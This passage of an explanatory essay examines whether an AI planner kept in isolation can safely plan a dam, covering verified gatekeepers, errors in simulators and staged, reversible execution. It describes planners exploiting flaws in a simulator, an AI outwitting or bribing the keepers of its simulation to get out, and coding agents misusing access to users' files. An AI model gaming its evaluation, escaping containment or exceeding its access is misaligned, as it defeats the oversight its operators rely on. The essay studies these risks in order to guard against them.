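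The ministry could demand proof only for the parts of the plan that people know how to model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guarantees among its research areas but says that sound world models "remain challenging to construct". It adds that a guarantee can cover only some parts of a system. It also says that a physicist can usually write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down the exact procedure by which they recognise their mother. The wall and the gates are more like the rocket. Nobody knows how to write a specification for whether a family will feel at home in a new town, so people would still have to judge the resettlement plan themselves, and they would make the usual errors.

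### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under davidad. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

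The programme has since moved away from that aim. In late 2025, it cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on a team that would develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, because davidad expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. The money went into tools for modelling and proof. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann, the new director, published in May 2026, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

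ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects that would have applied the gatekeeper to physical systems, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page. It did so because AI had advanced faster than expected and developers had made risky systems openly available, which ARIA had originally hoped they might not do. It allowed the first-round projects to run to their scheduled end. One of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

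By early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. An earlier American programme is a good precedent. According to Ammann, it showed that verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, could withstand sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The main obstacle was the human effort each proof took, which AI may greatly reduce.

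Software is a favourable case because engineers design computers to follow exact rules, so a mathematical model can fit them closely. Even there, seL4's proofs leave out timing. A valley is much harder to model, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the model more accurate. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to check with particular care. The plan lists water operations and the scheduling of construction projects among possible future uses, and describes planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees "relative to a formal model". A dam planner would be a tool of that kind, but the programme is due to end in late 2027, and its current call for proposals is only for software.

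## Does a plan made in a simulation work in the real world?

ARIA's planning tools would guarantee a plan only relative to a formal model. Any sealed planner has the same limit, because it can test its plans only in simulation. A dam that works on a simulated river, for example, may do worse on the real one for three reasons. Small errors in the simulation add up over a long plan. Picking the plan that looks best favours plans that the simulation overrates. And a planner that searches hard enough may exploit the simulation's flaws.

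### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a simulator has a 99% chance of predicting each step of a plan correctly, and a single wrong prediction means the real project leaves the predicted course. The chance that a 100-step plan stays on course is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how much such errors can matter. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A policy earns between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is a little below 1. The simulator's rewards are off by at most ε_R. Its probabilities for what happens next are off by at most ε_T, adding up the errors over all possible outcomes. The policy's real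 value V and its simulated value V̂ then satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

With a discount factor of γ, about 1/(1−γ) future steps matter to a plan's estimated value. The effect of errors in the simulated rewards grows in proportion to that number, and the effect of errors in predicting what happens next grows with its square.

With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps count and the highest possible value is 100. A simulator that is 99% right about each step has ε_T = 0.02. Even if it gets all the rewards right, its value estimate could be off by as much as 99 under the lemma, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Lobel and Parr show that this bound is looser than necessary, because it keeps adding new errors after the simulator has already got everything wrong. Their own bound is about 50, and it can't be improved without further assumptions. For a simulator that is 99.9% right, the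 lemma's bound is 9.9 and theirs is 9.0.

These are worst cases. To reach their bound, Lobel and Parr imagine a world with one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another that gives none, and a simulator that wrongly predicts a small chance of moving from the first to the second. Many real errors have shorter-lived effects. If operators check the reservoir every hour and adjust the gates, a bad forecast of Monday's inflow hardly matters by Wednesday. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual scores on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because its program looked a short way ahead and replanned at every step. But operators can't move a finished dam, so an error about the rock beneath it matters for as long as the dam stands.

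### The plan that looks best

Suppose the planner drafts 100 equally good designs. The simulator estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors, and the planner submits the design with the highest estimate. On average, that design looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, even though the simulator isn't biased towards any particular design. The gap is about 4.9 standard deviations with a million designs and 0.85 with three. The online reference article *Optimizer's curse* quotes the three-design example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the effect in 2006.

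Choosing the best-looking design is still worthwhile when the designs differ in true value. Suppose their true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of 100 designs will appear to be worth about 135 but will really be worth about 118. The ministry gains about 18 over a design picked at random, but will be disappointed if it was counting on 135. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm, in a correction to their paper, that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart.

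The ministry can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + (estimate − average) · v/(v + e),

where v is the variance of the designs' true values and e is the variance of the simulator's errors. In the example v and e are equal, so the correction halves the winner's lead and gives the right answer, 118. To use the formula, however, the ministry has to know how large the simulator's errors are.

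A faster planner won't make up for a poor simulator. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) shows that if no estimate is off by more than ε, and the search finds a plan whose estimate is within δ of the highest, the chosen plan is at most 2ε + δ worse than the best one. More computing power can reduce δ but doesn't change ε. The ministry also can't learn ε by checking the simulator's average error on past dams, because ε has to cover every design the planner might consider, including ones nobody has built.

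The gap between a plan's predicted and actual results can be very large. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on data from a randomised experiment, yet none of the gain it predicts is real. The model's errors are concentrated where there are few data, and the search for the best option favours exactly those areas. Similarly, a simulator might predict the behaviour of 60-metre dams very well and still greatly overrate a 250-metre dam.

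### Cheating the simulator

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. They trained a neural network on 10,000 rounds of random play to predict what would happen next. A small program then learned to dodge by playing only in the simulation those predictions created. In early attempts, it found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or put out their fireballs as they formed, which doesn't work in the actual game.

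Ha and Schmidhuber could make the simulation noisier by raising a setting called the temperature. The table gives the average number of time steps the program survived, out of a possible 2,100.

| Temperature during training | Score in the simulation | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

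Random play scored 210 in the actual game, so the programs with nearly perfect simulated scores were slightly worse than random. At the lowest temperature the simulated monsters never fired, so the program had nothing to learn from them. Noise made the simulator's flaws too unreliable to exploit, but too much noise made the simulation too hard to learn from. Still, the program trained at 1.30 played more consistently than the one trained at 1.15.

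A sealed planner could not have found the right temperature, because the simulated scores were highest where the actual scores were lowest. Ha and Schmidhuber learned that 1.15 was best by playing 100 rounds of the actual game at each setting. A ministry planning a dam can't run the same kind of test, because it would have to build a dam for each noise setting of its simulated river.

Some misjudgement of this kind is almost unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from uninteresting exceptions such as a model that ranks all policies correctly despite its errors. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. For a finite list of plans, such as one for each of eight valleys,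 nobody knows a simple condition that rules out exploitability.

Two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order may differ by very little, so the paper also works out a "safe horizon". This is the number of steps within which the model can't rate one policy better by more than a chosen amount when the other is really better by more than that amount. If the ministry sets the amount at one step's full reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps for a model that is 99% right about each step, and about 33 for one that is 99.9% right. Making the model ten times as accurate therefore lets the ministry plan only about three times as far ahead.

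Researchers can repair a flaw in a simulator once they have seen a planner exploit it, but they may first have to try the bad plan in the real world. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a program learning to make a humanoid robot lift a box discovered that if it moved the hand into a lifting pose, the simulated box would jump into the robot's grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, where it failed, and retrained the simulator on recordings of what happened. This method works well when failure is harmless, as when a robot closes its hand on air.

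### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Learned simulators have become much better since 2018. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft, a game of mining and building. It learned a simulator of the game from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside that simulator. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 hour-long sessions of the actual game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it got a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

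Dreamer 4 succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but no earlier system had found diamonds after learning from recordings alone. Practice in the simulator helped, since Dreamer 4 did better than a version that only imitated the recorded players, especially on the hardest items.

A person playing inside the simulator could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator tested. But the simulator takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes turn into other objects. Dreamer 4 worked around these flaws by never simulating a whole game. It started its practice from moments in the recordings and used a learned estimate of how much reward would come later.

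An earlier Dreamer could practise in the live game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps. That figure counts copies that ever found a diamond, while Dreamer 4's counts sessions that produced one, so comparing them doesn't show how much Dreamer 4 lost by learning in isolation.

Minecraft also suits isolated learning unusually well, because its rules are the same in every session and the people in the recordings had already done most of what Dreamer 4 needed to learn. The ministry, by contrast, has no recordings of what happens when this valley is flooded.

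### Robots in 2026

Robots are a harder test because nobody has written the rules of the physical world into a program. A video simulator can produce a convincing film of a robot at work and still be wrong about whether the robot is holding a cup. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GroundedDream* that training usually rewards a simulator for getting the whole picture right, while the robot's success often depends on the small patch where the gripper touches the object. A simulated object may even snap into the gripper before anything has touched it.

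One way to correct a video simulator is to add a second network that compares its videos with recordings of the same actions, giving more weight to how the scene changes than to how it looks. In one study, this cut the chance that the simulator would rank a failed sequence of actions above a successful one from about 29% to 15%. The simulator was also trained on recordings of failures, because a simulator trained mostly on successes tends to predict success too often. After practice in the improved simulator, real robots' success rate on four tasks was 20 percentage points higher than at the start, and 12 points higher than after practice in the uncorrected one.

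In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WorldSample* (2026) reports a rise from 56% to 82% on five tasks, but its robots also practised in the real world throughout, which isolated planning forbids.

Other researchers use simulators to test robot policies rather than train them. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies in a learned video simulator for 30 seconds at a time, and an AI model scored the videos. The scores correlated with the policies' results on real robots at 0.989, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

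If a simulator's scores correlate highly with real results, it ranks policies in roughly the right order, but it can still be badly wrong about how well any of them will do. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully every time in reality but only 34% of the time in simulation, although the correlation across policies on that task was 0.88. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite bias, with scores slightly higher in the simulator than on real robots. If the ministry has already decided to build and only needs to choose a valley, a simulator that gets the order right may be enough. To decide whether to build at all, the ministry has to know how likely the best plan is to fail, and in the toy model that decision changed at a failure rate of around 1%.

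These correlations may also overstate how well a plan formed in isolation would work in the real world. The eight policies in *RoboWorld* were trained elsewhere, so they had no chance to learn the simulator's weaknesses. Ha and Schmidhuber's programs were trained inside their simulator, and the ones with the best simulated scores did worst in the actual game.

A few real trials can show how far to trust a simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of work on AI in the physical world, describes a method called SureSim, which combines many simulated runs with a few runs done both in simulation and in the real world. The additional simulated runs make the estimate of real-world performance more precise if the simulator predicts real results well, and add nothing if it predicts them badly. The ministry could similarly run its simulator on existing dams, preferably ones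 the simulator's builders hadn't used, and compare the results with the dams' histories. In an encouraging example from the same overview, Google's Gemini Robotics team searched a simulator for unsafe behaviour and then reproduced what they found on a real robot. A simulated disaster can be a useful warning even if the simulator is poor at estimating how often it would happen.

The successes so far are mostly in games and short handling tasks, where errors have little time to build up, the rules stay the same, and researchers have plenty of recordings of similar situations. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the simulation lemma that includes the last of these conditions. Its error bound grows as a policy departs from the behaviour that produced the data. By that standard, a plan for an ordinary dam on an ordinary river should transfer fairly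 well, but simulated results become less reliable as the planner becomes more original.

### Pessimistic planning

If simulators are most misleading where data are scarce, a planner can mark down plans that rely on those parts. One way to do this is to train several models on the same data and see where they disagree. Each plan then gets the score

m − λd,

where m is the models' average prediction, d is how much they disagree, and λ is a number chosen by the operators.

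Suppose the models' estimated value is 80 for a conventional dam, with a disagreement of 5, and 100 for a daring one, with a disagreement of 30. With λ = 1, the scores are 75 and 70, and the planner recommends the conventional dam. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 77.5 and 85, and it recommends the daring one.

A stricter method, called MOReL, ends a simulated run with a bad result if it reaches a poorly understood situation. Dreamer 4 used a related but milder method, a penalty for behaving very differently from the players in its recordings.

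A pessimistic planner rejects good ideas along with bad ones. If the daring dam is worth 100, the ministry loses 20 by building the other, and it will probably never find out. A robot that can practise safely may do better with the opposite rule, which is to try whatever it understands least so that it learns. A sealed planner can't learn that way, so it has to give up some originality.

The operators also have to choose λ, and they can't work out the right value from simulated results, just as they couldn't work out the right temperature for Doom that way. If λ is very high, the planner will rank building nothing above almost any new dam, unless it applies the same penalty to its forecasts of what the river will do without a dam.

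Disagreement between models also reveals only the gaps that they fill in differently. If every model leaves out landslides, the penalty won't reflect the risk of another disaster like the one at Vajont.

### How much can a planner work out by thinking?

Some of these limits might matter less for a planner far more intelligent than we are. The best-known argument for this is Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. In the story, a civilisation of very clever people discovers that it lives inside a simulation run by slower, duller beings. The beings send in a few pictures. For the people inside, ages pass between pictures, and they use the time to work out the physics of the outside world and eventually outwit the beings. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

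Critics reply that data limit what anyone can infer, however long they think. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D,

P(A | D)/P(B | D) = P(A)/P(B) × P(D | A)/P(D | B).

If A and B predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the data don't change the odds. For the apple, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a millionth of a millimetre, which no webcam could detect.

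Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have the theory in mind, not that it would believe it, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A very intelligent planner could probably learn much more than engineers do from a century of river records, but it still couldn't learn what the records hold no evidence about. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault under the dam site, and the existing survey would look the same with or without one. However long the planner thinks, it should still put the chance at 5%. If somebody then drills a borehole that would hit the fault nine times out of ten if it were there, and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

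An intelligent planner can get by with fewer experiments because it can tell which ones are worth doing, but it still needs some. This is less of an obstacle for a dam, because drilling boreholes doesn't cause flooding. The planner could ask for boreholes in a first report and write the plan after somebody has loaded the results. The ministry would have to treat that request as an output like any other, and the results as a new input.

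### A virtual world with people in it

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw a dilemma in keeping an AI in a virtual world. A simple world is enough for technical questions. An AI could design a turbine in a world with little besides water and steel, and it would learn almost nothing about its keepers. Social questions need a world with realistic people, and building one would give the AI the detailed knowledge of people that its keepers most want to withhold.

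The computer scientist Bill Hibbard accepted the detailed world and tried to make it safe in other ways. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "decision support system" for testing AI designs, which works in four stages:

1. One AI learns a model of the world, including its people. It only watches. Many weaker AI systems, which Hibbard assumes are safe, talk with people and so provide it with examples of how they respond.
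2. The operators build a simulated world from this model and put the AI they want to test inside. They define its goals entirely in terms of the simulated world.
3. The simulation runs to a fixed end date, and the operators repeat it many times to get a range of possible futures.
4. Only then does anyone look. People can zoom in on any place at any date, as on an interactive map, and calculate figures such as average health or wealth.

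An AI that realised it was in a simulation might try to bribe its operators by offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulated one to suit it. To prevent this, nobody looks until the simulation has ended, when any offer would come too late to benefit the AI. Hibbard thinks an AI whose goals concern only the simulated world has no more reason to want to leave it than we have to want to enter it.

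That is true of an AI that has the goals its designers wrote down, but training may not produce such an AI. Hibbard worried more that the operators might be tempted to let a capable AI out for their own ends, which is partly why he wanted the test results made public. The first stage also requires a machine to watch a great many people talking to their AI assistants. If the simulated people matter morally, each run could harm a whole population of them.

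In Hibbard's proposal, the simulated futures would show what the tested AI is trying to bring about, but he doesn't claim they would be accurate forecasts. The simulation can be wrong about a great deal and still be useful for this purpose. If a dam planner in the simulation keeps emptying the valley by cutting off its food supply, the ministry learns something important about the planner, even if the simulated harvests are off by a third. Good behavior in the simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulation may have left out the situation in which the planner would behave badly.

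### Water and people

Some parts of the dam plan transfer to the real world better than others. Predictions about water transfer easily because water will obey the same laws in fifty years as it does now, and those laws don't change in response to the plan. Engineers can also test a spillway design on a scale model in a laboratory, which gives the ministry experimental evidence before the dam is built. Silt is harder to test this way because grains ground down to one-fiftieth of their size tend to stick together. Rock follows known laws too, but every site is different, so the simulation is only as accurate as the site survey.

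The people in the valley will read the plan and change their behaviour in response. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a policy based on past behaviour can fail when people adapt to the policy. Suppose that in earlier resettlements, 80% of households accepted the first offer. The planner budgets for 800 of the valley's 1,000 households to accept at once, and sets aside much larger payments for the 200 that hold out. Once the plan is public, the 800 can see that they would get more money by refusing, so the 80% figure, though accurate for earlier resettlements, is no longer a good guide to what they will do.

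A smarter planner could try to predict this reaction too, but it would need a more detailed model of the residents, and publishing its forecast could again change how they bargain.

It may be better to choose a plan that depends less on the forecast. If the ministry pays every household the same generous price whenever it agrees to move, nobody gains by waiting, and the budget doesn't depend on guessing who will hold out. This might cost more than the cleverest plan from the simulation. The ministry can also ask residents what they would accept, though some will exaggerate, or make binding offers before construction starts and count how many families sign.

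## Can an approved plan be carried out in steps that can still be stopped or undone?

A ministry's plan for a dam may rest on a simulation that models the valley incorrectly. If the ministry carries out the plan in steps, it can compare each result with the forecast and stop when they don't match. But someone must still have the authority to stop the work, and that depends on what the ministry approved.

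### A list of actions or a rule

The simplest plan to approve is a fixed list of actions, such as drilling at a chosen site, diverting the river in May and pouring the foundation in June. Reviewers then know exactly what they are agreeing to. But if the list has ten steps and each independently has a 90% chance of going as expected, all ten will go as expected only about 35% of the time. The rest of the time, the contractors will face a situation the list doesn't cover.

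The planner could instead work out what to do after every possible result. If each step can turn out in three ways, ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Even at one minute per path, which is little time to judge ten construction decisions, a reviewer would need 123 eight-hour days to read them all.

A rule is much shorter, because it specifies what to do in each kind of situation. "If more than 20 litres a second leak under the foundation, stop and seal the rock" covers thousands of paths in one sentence, and reviewers can check it. Some rules leave more to judgement. "Seal the rock if the leak looks dangerous" requires somebody to decide what looks dangerous, and if the planner decides, the ministry has approved the planner's judgement more than a specific plan. At the extreme, the rule is a neural network that turns measurements into instructions, and approving it is much like releasing a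 sovereign.

### Planning again after each step

Engineers who run chemical plants often use a method called model predictive control. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures what happened and plans again. Starting from the measured state s₀, it chooses actions a₀ to a_{H−1} that minimise

c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}), where s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k).

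Here c is the cost of a step, f is the model's prediction of the next state, and H is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The controller carries out a₀ and discards the rest of the plan. Each new plan starts from a fresh measurement, so the model's errors have less time to build up.

The ministry could work the same way. It would approve one step, the contractors would carry it out, and technicians would load the results into the sealed planner, which would propose the next step. Reviewers would consider three outcomes at a time instead of 59,049 paths. They would still need to see the later steps in outline, since a harmless first step can lead to an outcome they would reject.

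It helps if each step has a definite end. Arbital describes tasks that a system can finish with limited effort, within a limited region of space and time. "Raise the water to 40 metres and hold it there for a year" is one such task, while "manage the reservoir" is not.

Approving each step separately causes delay. If each approval takes three weeks and each step takes 27 weeks, the ministry spends 10% of its time waiting. If it reviewed every week's work separately, that would rise to 75%. Some decisions can't wait for approval, because a flood may arrive within hours. For those, the ministry has to approve a rule for the gates in advance and require the operators to come back to the ministry if river conditions fall outside what the rule was meant for.

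More frequent approvals can also be less careful, since a panel that has approved many routine requests may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI coding agents that misused access to people's files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

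Each new run of the planner is also another chance for a leak, and the planner learns what is happening outside from the measurements loaded between runs.

### When the world changes after approval

Programmers have long dealt with a similar problem, called "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks a fact and later acts as though it were still true. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which may read a calendar in one step and book a meeting several steps later, after somebody else has taken the slot. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the gap can last seconds or longer for an agent using a web browser, because the model needs time to choose its next action.

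For a dam, the gap between approving the plan and carrying it out lasts years. Suppose each month there is a 2% chance of an event that would have changed the reviewers' decision, such as a new crack in the hillside. The chance of at least one such event within two years of approval is about 38%.

*Atomicity for Agents* recommends checking again immediately before acting. This leaves less time for the page to change, but it can still change between the second check and the click. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also limits each approval to one action, one destination and one period of time. Before making file changes permanent, the system confirms that they still match the ones it prepared.

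The ministry could write its permits in the same way. A permit to close the gates would name the water level and the season, list the facts the decision depended on, and expire after a few months. Inspectors could recheck the list on the morning of the closure without repeating the whole review. They would miss changes to anything nobody had thought to list, so the ministry should review the whole plan again after a long delay.

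### How software agents hold back their effects

Reversible action is easiest to try in software, because copying a file takes almost no effort. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting an agent act first and having people judge the result, which they argued is often easier than judging the agent's code beforehand. Their program paired each action with another that would undo it. It could ask a language model to write the undo action and test the pair in a separate environment. It could also rely on existing tools, since many databases can cancel changes that haven't been made final, and the program Git keeps earlier versions of files. When an action couldn't be undone, the program limited what the agent could reach. They also suggested that online services offer "dry runs", which show what a request would do without doing it. The paper presents a design and doesn't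 measure how often the undo actions work.

Several newer systems reverse isolated planning by letting the agent act first, but they hold its changes back until someone approves them. Zhong and colleagues built one called YoloFS, which sits between an agent and the computer's files. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay the same unless the user commits the changes, which the user can also discard. The agent can go back to an earlier state by itself, but it can't commit anything.

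Cordon also covers actions that reach other people. It makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox, then checks them together before releasing any. In one example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to its team. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they could leak the key.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler approach, in which the sandbox copies the working folder before a risky command and restores the copy if the command fails.

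| System | Test | Result | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's sandbox | 20 commands that failed | Restored the folder every time | 1.8 seconds on a 4.7-second installation |
| YoloFS | 11 commands with hidden destructive effects | The agent undid the damage in 8 cases, and in 3 it was still waiting for the user's decision | File access at most about 2% slower |
| Cordon | 45 risky tasks | Stopped all 45 before any harm took effect, compared with 14 for defences modelled on existing ones | Tasks took 22.7% longer when a person approved every request |

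Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but the timings in the paper work out to 39%. More seriously, the sandbox restores the folder only when a command reports an error, so if a command does the wrong thing without reporting one, the change becomes permanent.

YoloFS can catch that kind of mistake, though the agent doesn't always recognise it. In one of the three cases left for the user, the agent noticed that a script had deleted the project's source code but took this to be a normal part of the job. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a strange deletion was easier to spot than in a large project. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task with it and 0.9 times without. So holding changes back can reduce interruptions, because the user reviews the results once at the end.

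Cordon got a perfect score on the 45 tasks, but its designers built them around the kinds of risk it looks for. It may do worse on tasks that involve other risks.

Rollback can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found that restoring an old copy of a file can erase work that a colleague has added since. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some agent systems restore files but leave running programs unchanged, so the two no longer match. *Planarian* (2026) describes a way to restore local files and remote databases together. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember their past work, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

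### Simulating one action at a time

An agent can also test an action in a simulation before taking it. The agents in *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) plan a whole sequence of actions using simulated responses before carrying it out, which is isolated planning on a small scale. The web agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) simulates several candidate actions and can propose new ones if they all look bad.

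So far, the benefits of simulation have been uneven. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment to try things out in. Some agents used simulation less than 1% of the time. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions they got, and in some cases they did up to 5% worse with simulation than without it. These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at using simulation.

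Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested more recent models on 360 desktop tasks. The best model completed 65.7% of them by acting directly, and 71.0% when it had a written tutorial and a second step in which it chose among three possible actions. Adding real screenshots of what each action would lead to, as a perfect simulator would provide, resulted in a success rate between 70.1% and 72.3%, depending on how far ahead the screenshots went. The screenshots did help when there was no tutorial. The main obstacle was that the model often couldn't tell from a screenshot whether the task was going well, and a dam's reviewers could have the same trouble with a perfect forecast.

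*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that looking only a few steps ahead takes little computation but is short-sighted, while the number of futures in a deep search grows exponentially. With three choices at every step, five steps give 243 futures.

Simulation may be more useful for training. In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a text-only simulation to correct an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. On one real system, this cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 66.5% to 13.0%.

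### What nobody can take back

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

A sent message fails the last condition, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget it. *L3M* (2026) says that undoing an agent's work "cannot recall what the world already saw". Similarly, if an agent reveals a password, its owner can change it, but a thief keeps any files already copied. A payment to another company usually fails the second condition, since the company has to agree to send the money back.

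Such actions are common. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class. The definitions were hard to apply, even for the people who wrote them. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter.

When nobody can undo an action, it may still be possible to make up for it. Database researchers worked out a method for this in 1987, and *POLAR* (2026) traces how later systems adapted it for AI agents. Each step of a long job comes with a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the program runs those actions in reverse order. For example, if an AI agent arranging a trip can't book the hotel, it cancels the train and then the flight, and pays the cancellation fees. *POLAR* criticizes the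 systems it reviews because people can examine the compensating actions only after the program has run them. The ministry should ask to see these actions before it approves a plan.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) also argues that once an agent has taken a step that people can compensate for but not undo, better planning can't reduce the burden of compensating. People can reduce it only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps. For a dam, this might mean building large outlets near the base, so that operators can drain the reservoir quickly, and leaving the houses standing for as long as possible.

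The planner shouldn't decide which steps count as reversible. In *L3M*, the software works out how reversible each of a tool's effects is and rates the tool by the least reversible one. A tool's own declaration can lower its reversibility rating but not raise it. By the same standard, a construction stage that drains away cleanly but ruins one family's well is irreversible.

### Filling the reservoir in stages

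The ministry could divide the dam project into four stages.

| Stage | What the ministry learns | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: boreholes and interviews | Whether there is a fault, and what families want | Nearly everything, except that people now know which valley it is considering |
| Small trial: a temporary barrier on a side stream, and new homes for a few volunteers | How much silt arrives, and whether the families settle | Workers remove the barrier, and the families can go home |
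| Partial filling, behind the finished wall but below the lowest house | Whether the foundation leaks and the hillsides move | Operators drain the water, but the money for the wall is gone |
| Full filling | How the dam behaves under its full load | Very little |

The plan becomes irreversible before the final filling. Crews will clear the houses some months earlier, because the towns have to be empty before the water reaches them. Once the houses are cleared and the families have scattered, keeping the valley dry won't bring the towns back. The ministry therefore needs its strictest approval before the clearance begins.

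It could also pass that point without voting on it. Suppose it closes the valley's school in one stage, reroutes the bus in another and stops repairing the road in a third. It can reverse each decision, but by the time the panel meets to discuss the flooding, most families may have left. Cordon looks for this mistake in software, where a sequence can be unacceptable even though each step is acceptable. Reviewers should judge each stage together with the earlier ones.

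Before anyone clears a house, the ministry should ask for several kinds of evidence:

- Leaks and movements in the hillsides stayed within limits that the reviewers set before the partial filling, through at least one wet season.
- A second team, working from its own survey, thinks that the full load will be safe.
- Operators have drained the reservoir at least once, as fast as they would need to in an emergency.
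- New homes are ready, and the families have seen them.

The second item is necessary because partial filling is a weak test of the wall. The force of water against a dam grows with the square of the depth, so a reservoir filled to half its final depth exerts only a quarter of the final force. Even at 90% of the final depth, the force is only 81% of its final value.

Draining isn't always safe either. The engineers at Vajont also filled their reservoir in stages. In 1960 a long crack opened in the mountainside, and the movement slowed when they lowered the water. They concluded they could control the slope by raising and lowering the reservoir. In October 1963 they were lowering it again when the mountainside fell. A soaked slope can become less stable when the water pressing against it goes down. Stopping can be dangerous too, since a flood may wash away a half-built earth dam. The ministry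 should therefore plan its pauses for times when the river can pass safely.

Despite these limits, a partial filling can be very valuable. In the toy model with one bad plan in twenty, building after review was worth −19.5. Suppose a partial filling reveals 60% of the bad dams that the reviewers missed and never condemns a good one. Suppose also that the delay subtracts another 5 and abandoning a finished wall subtracts 100. The project is then worth about 35, and only about 0.5% of the dams that reach the last stage are bad. The project would roughly break even if the partial filling revealed just a quarter of the bad dams that the reviewers missed.

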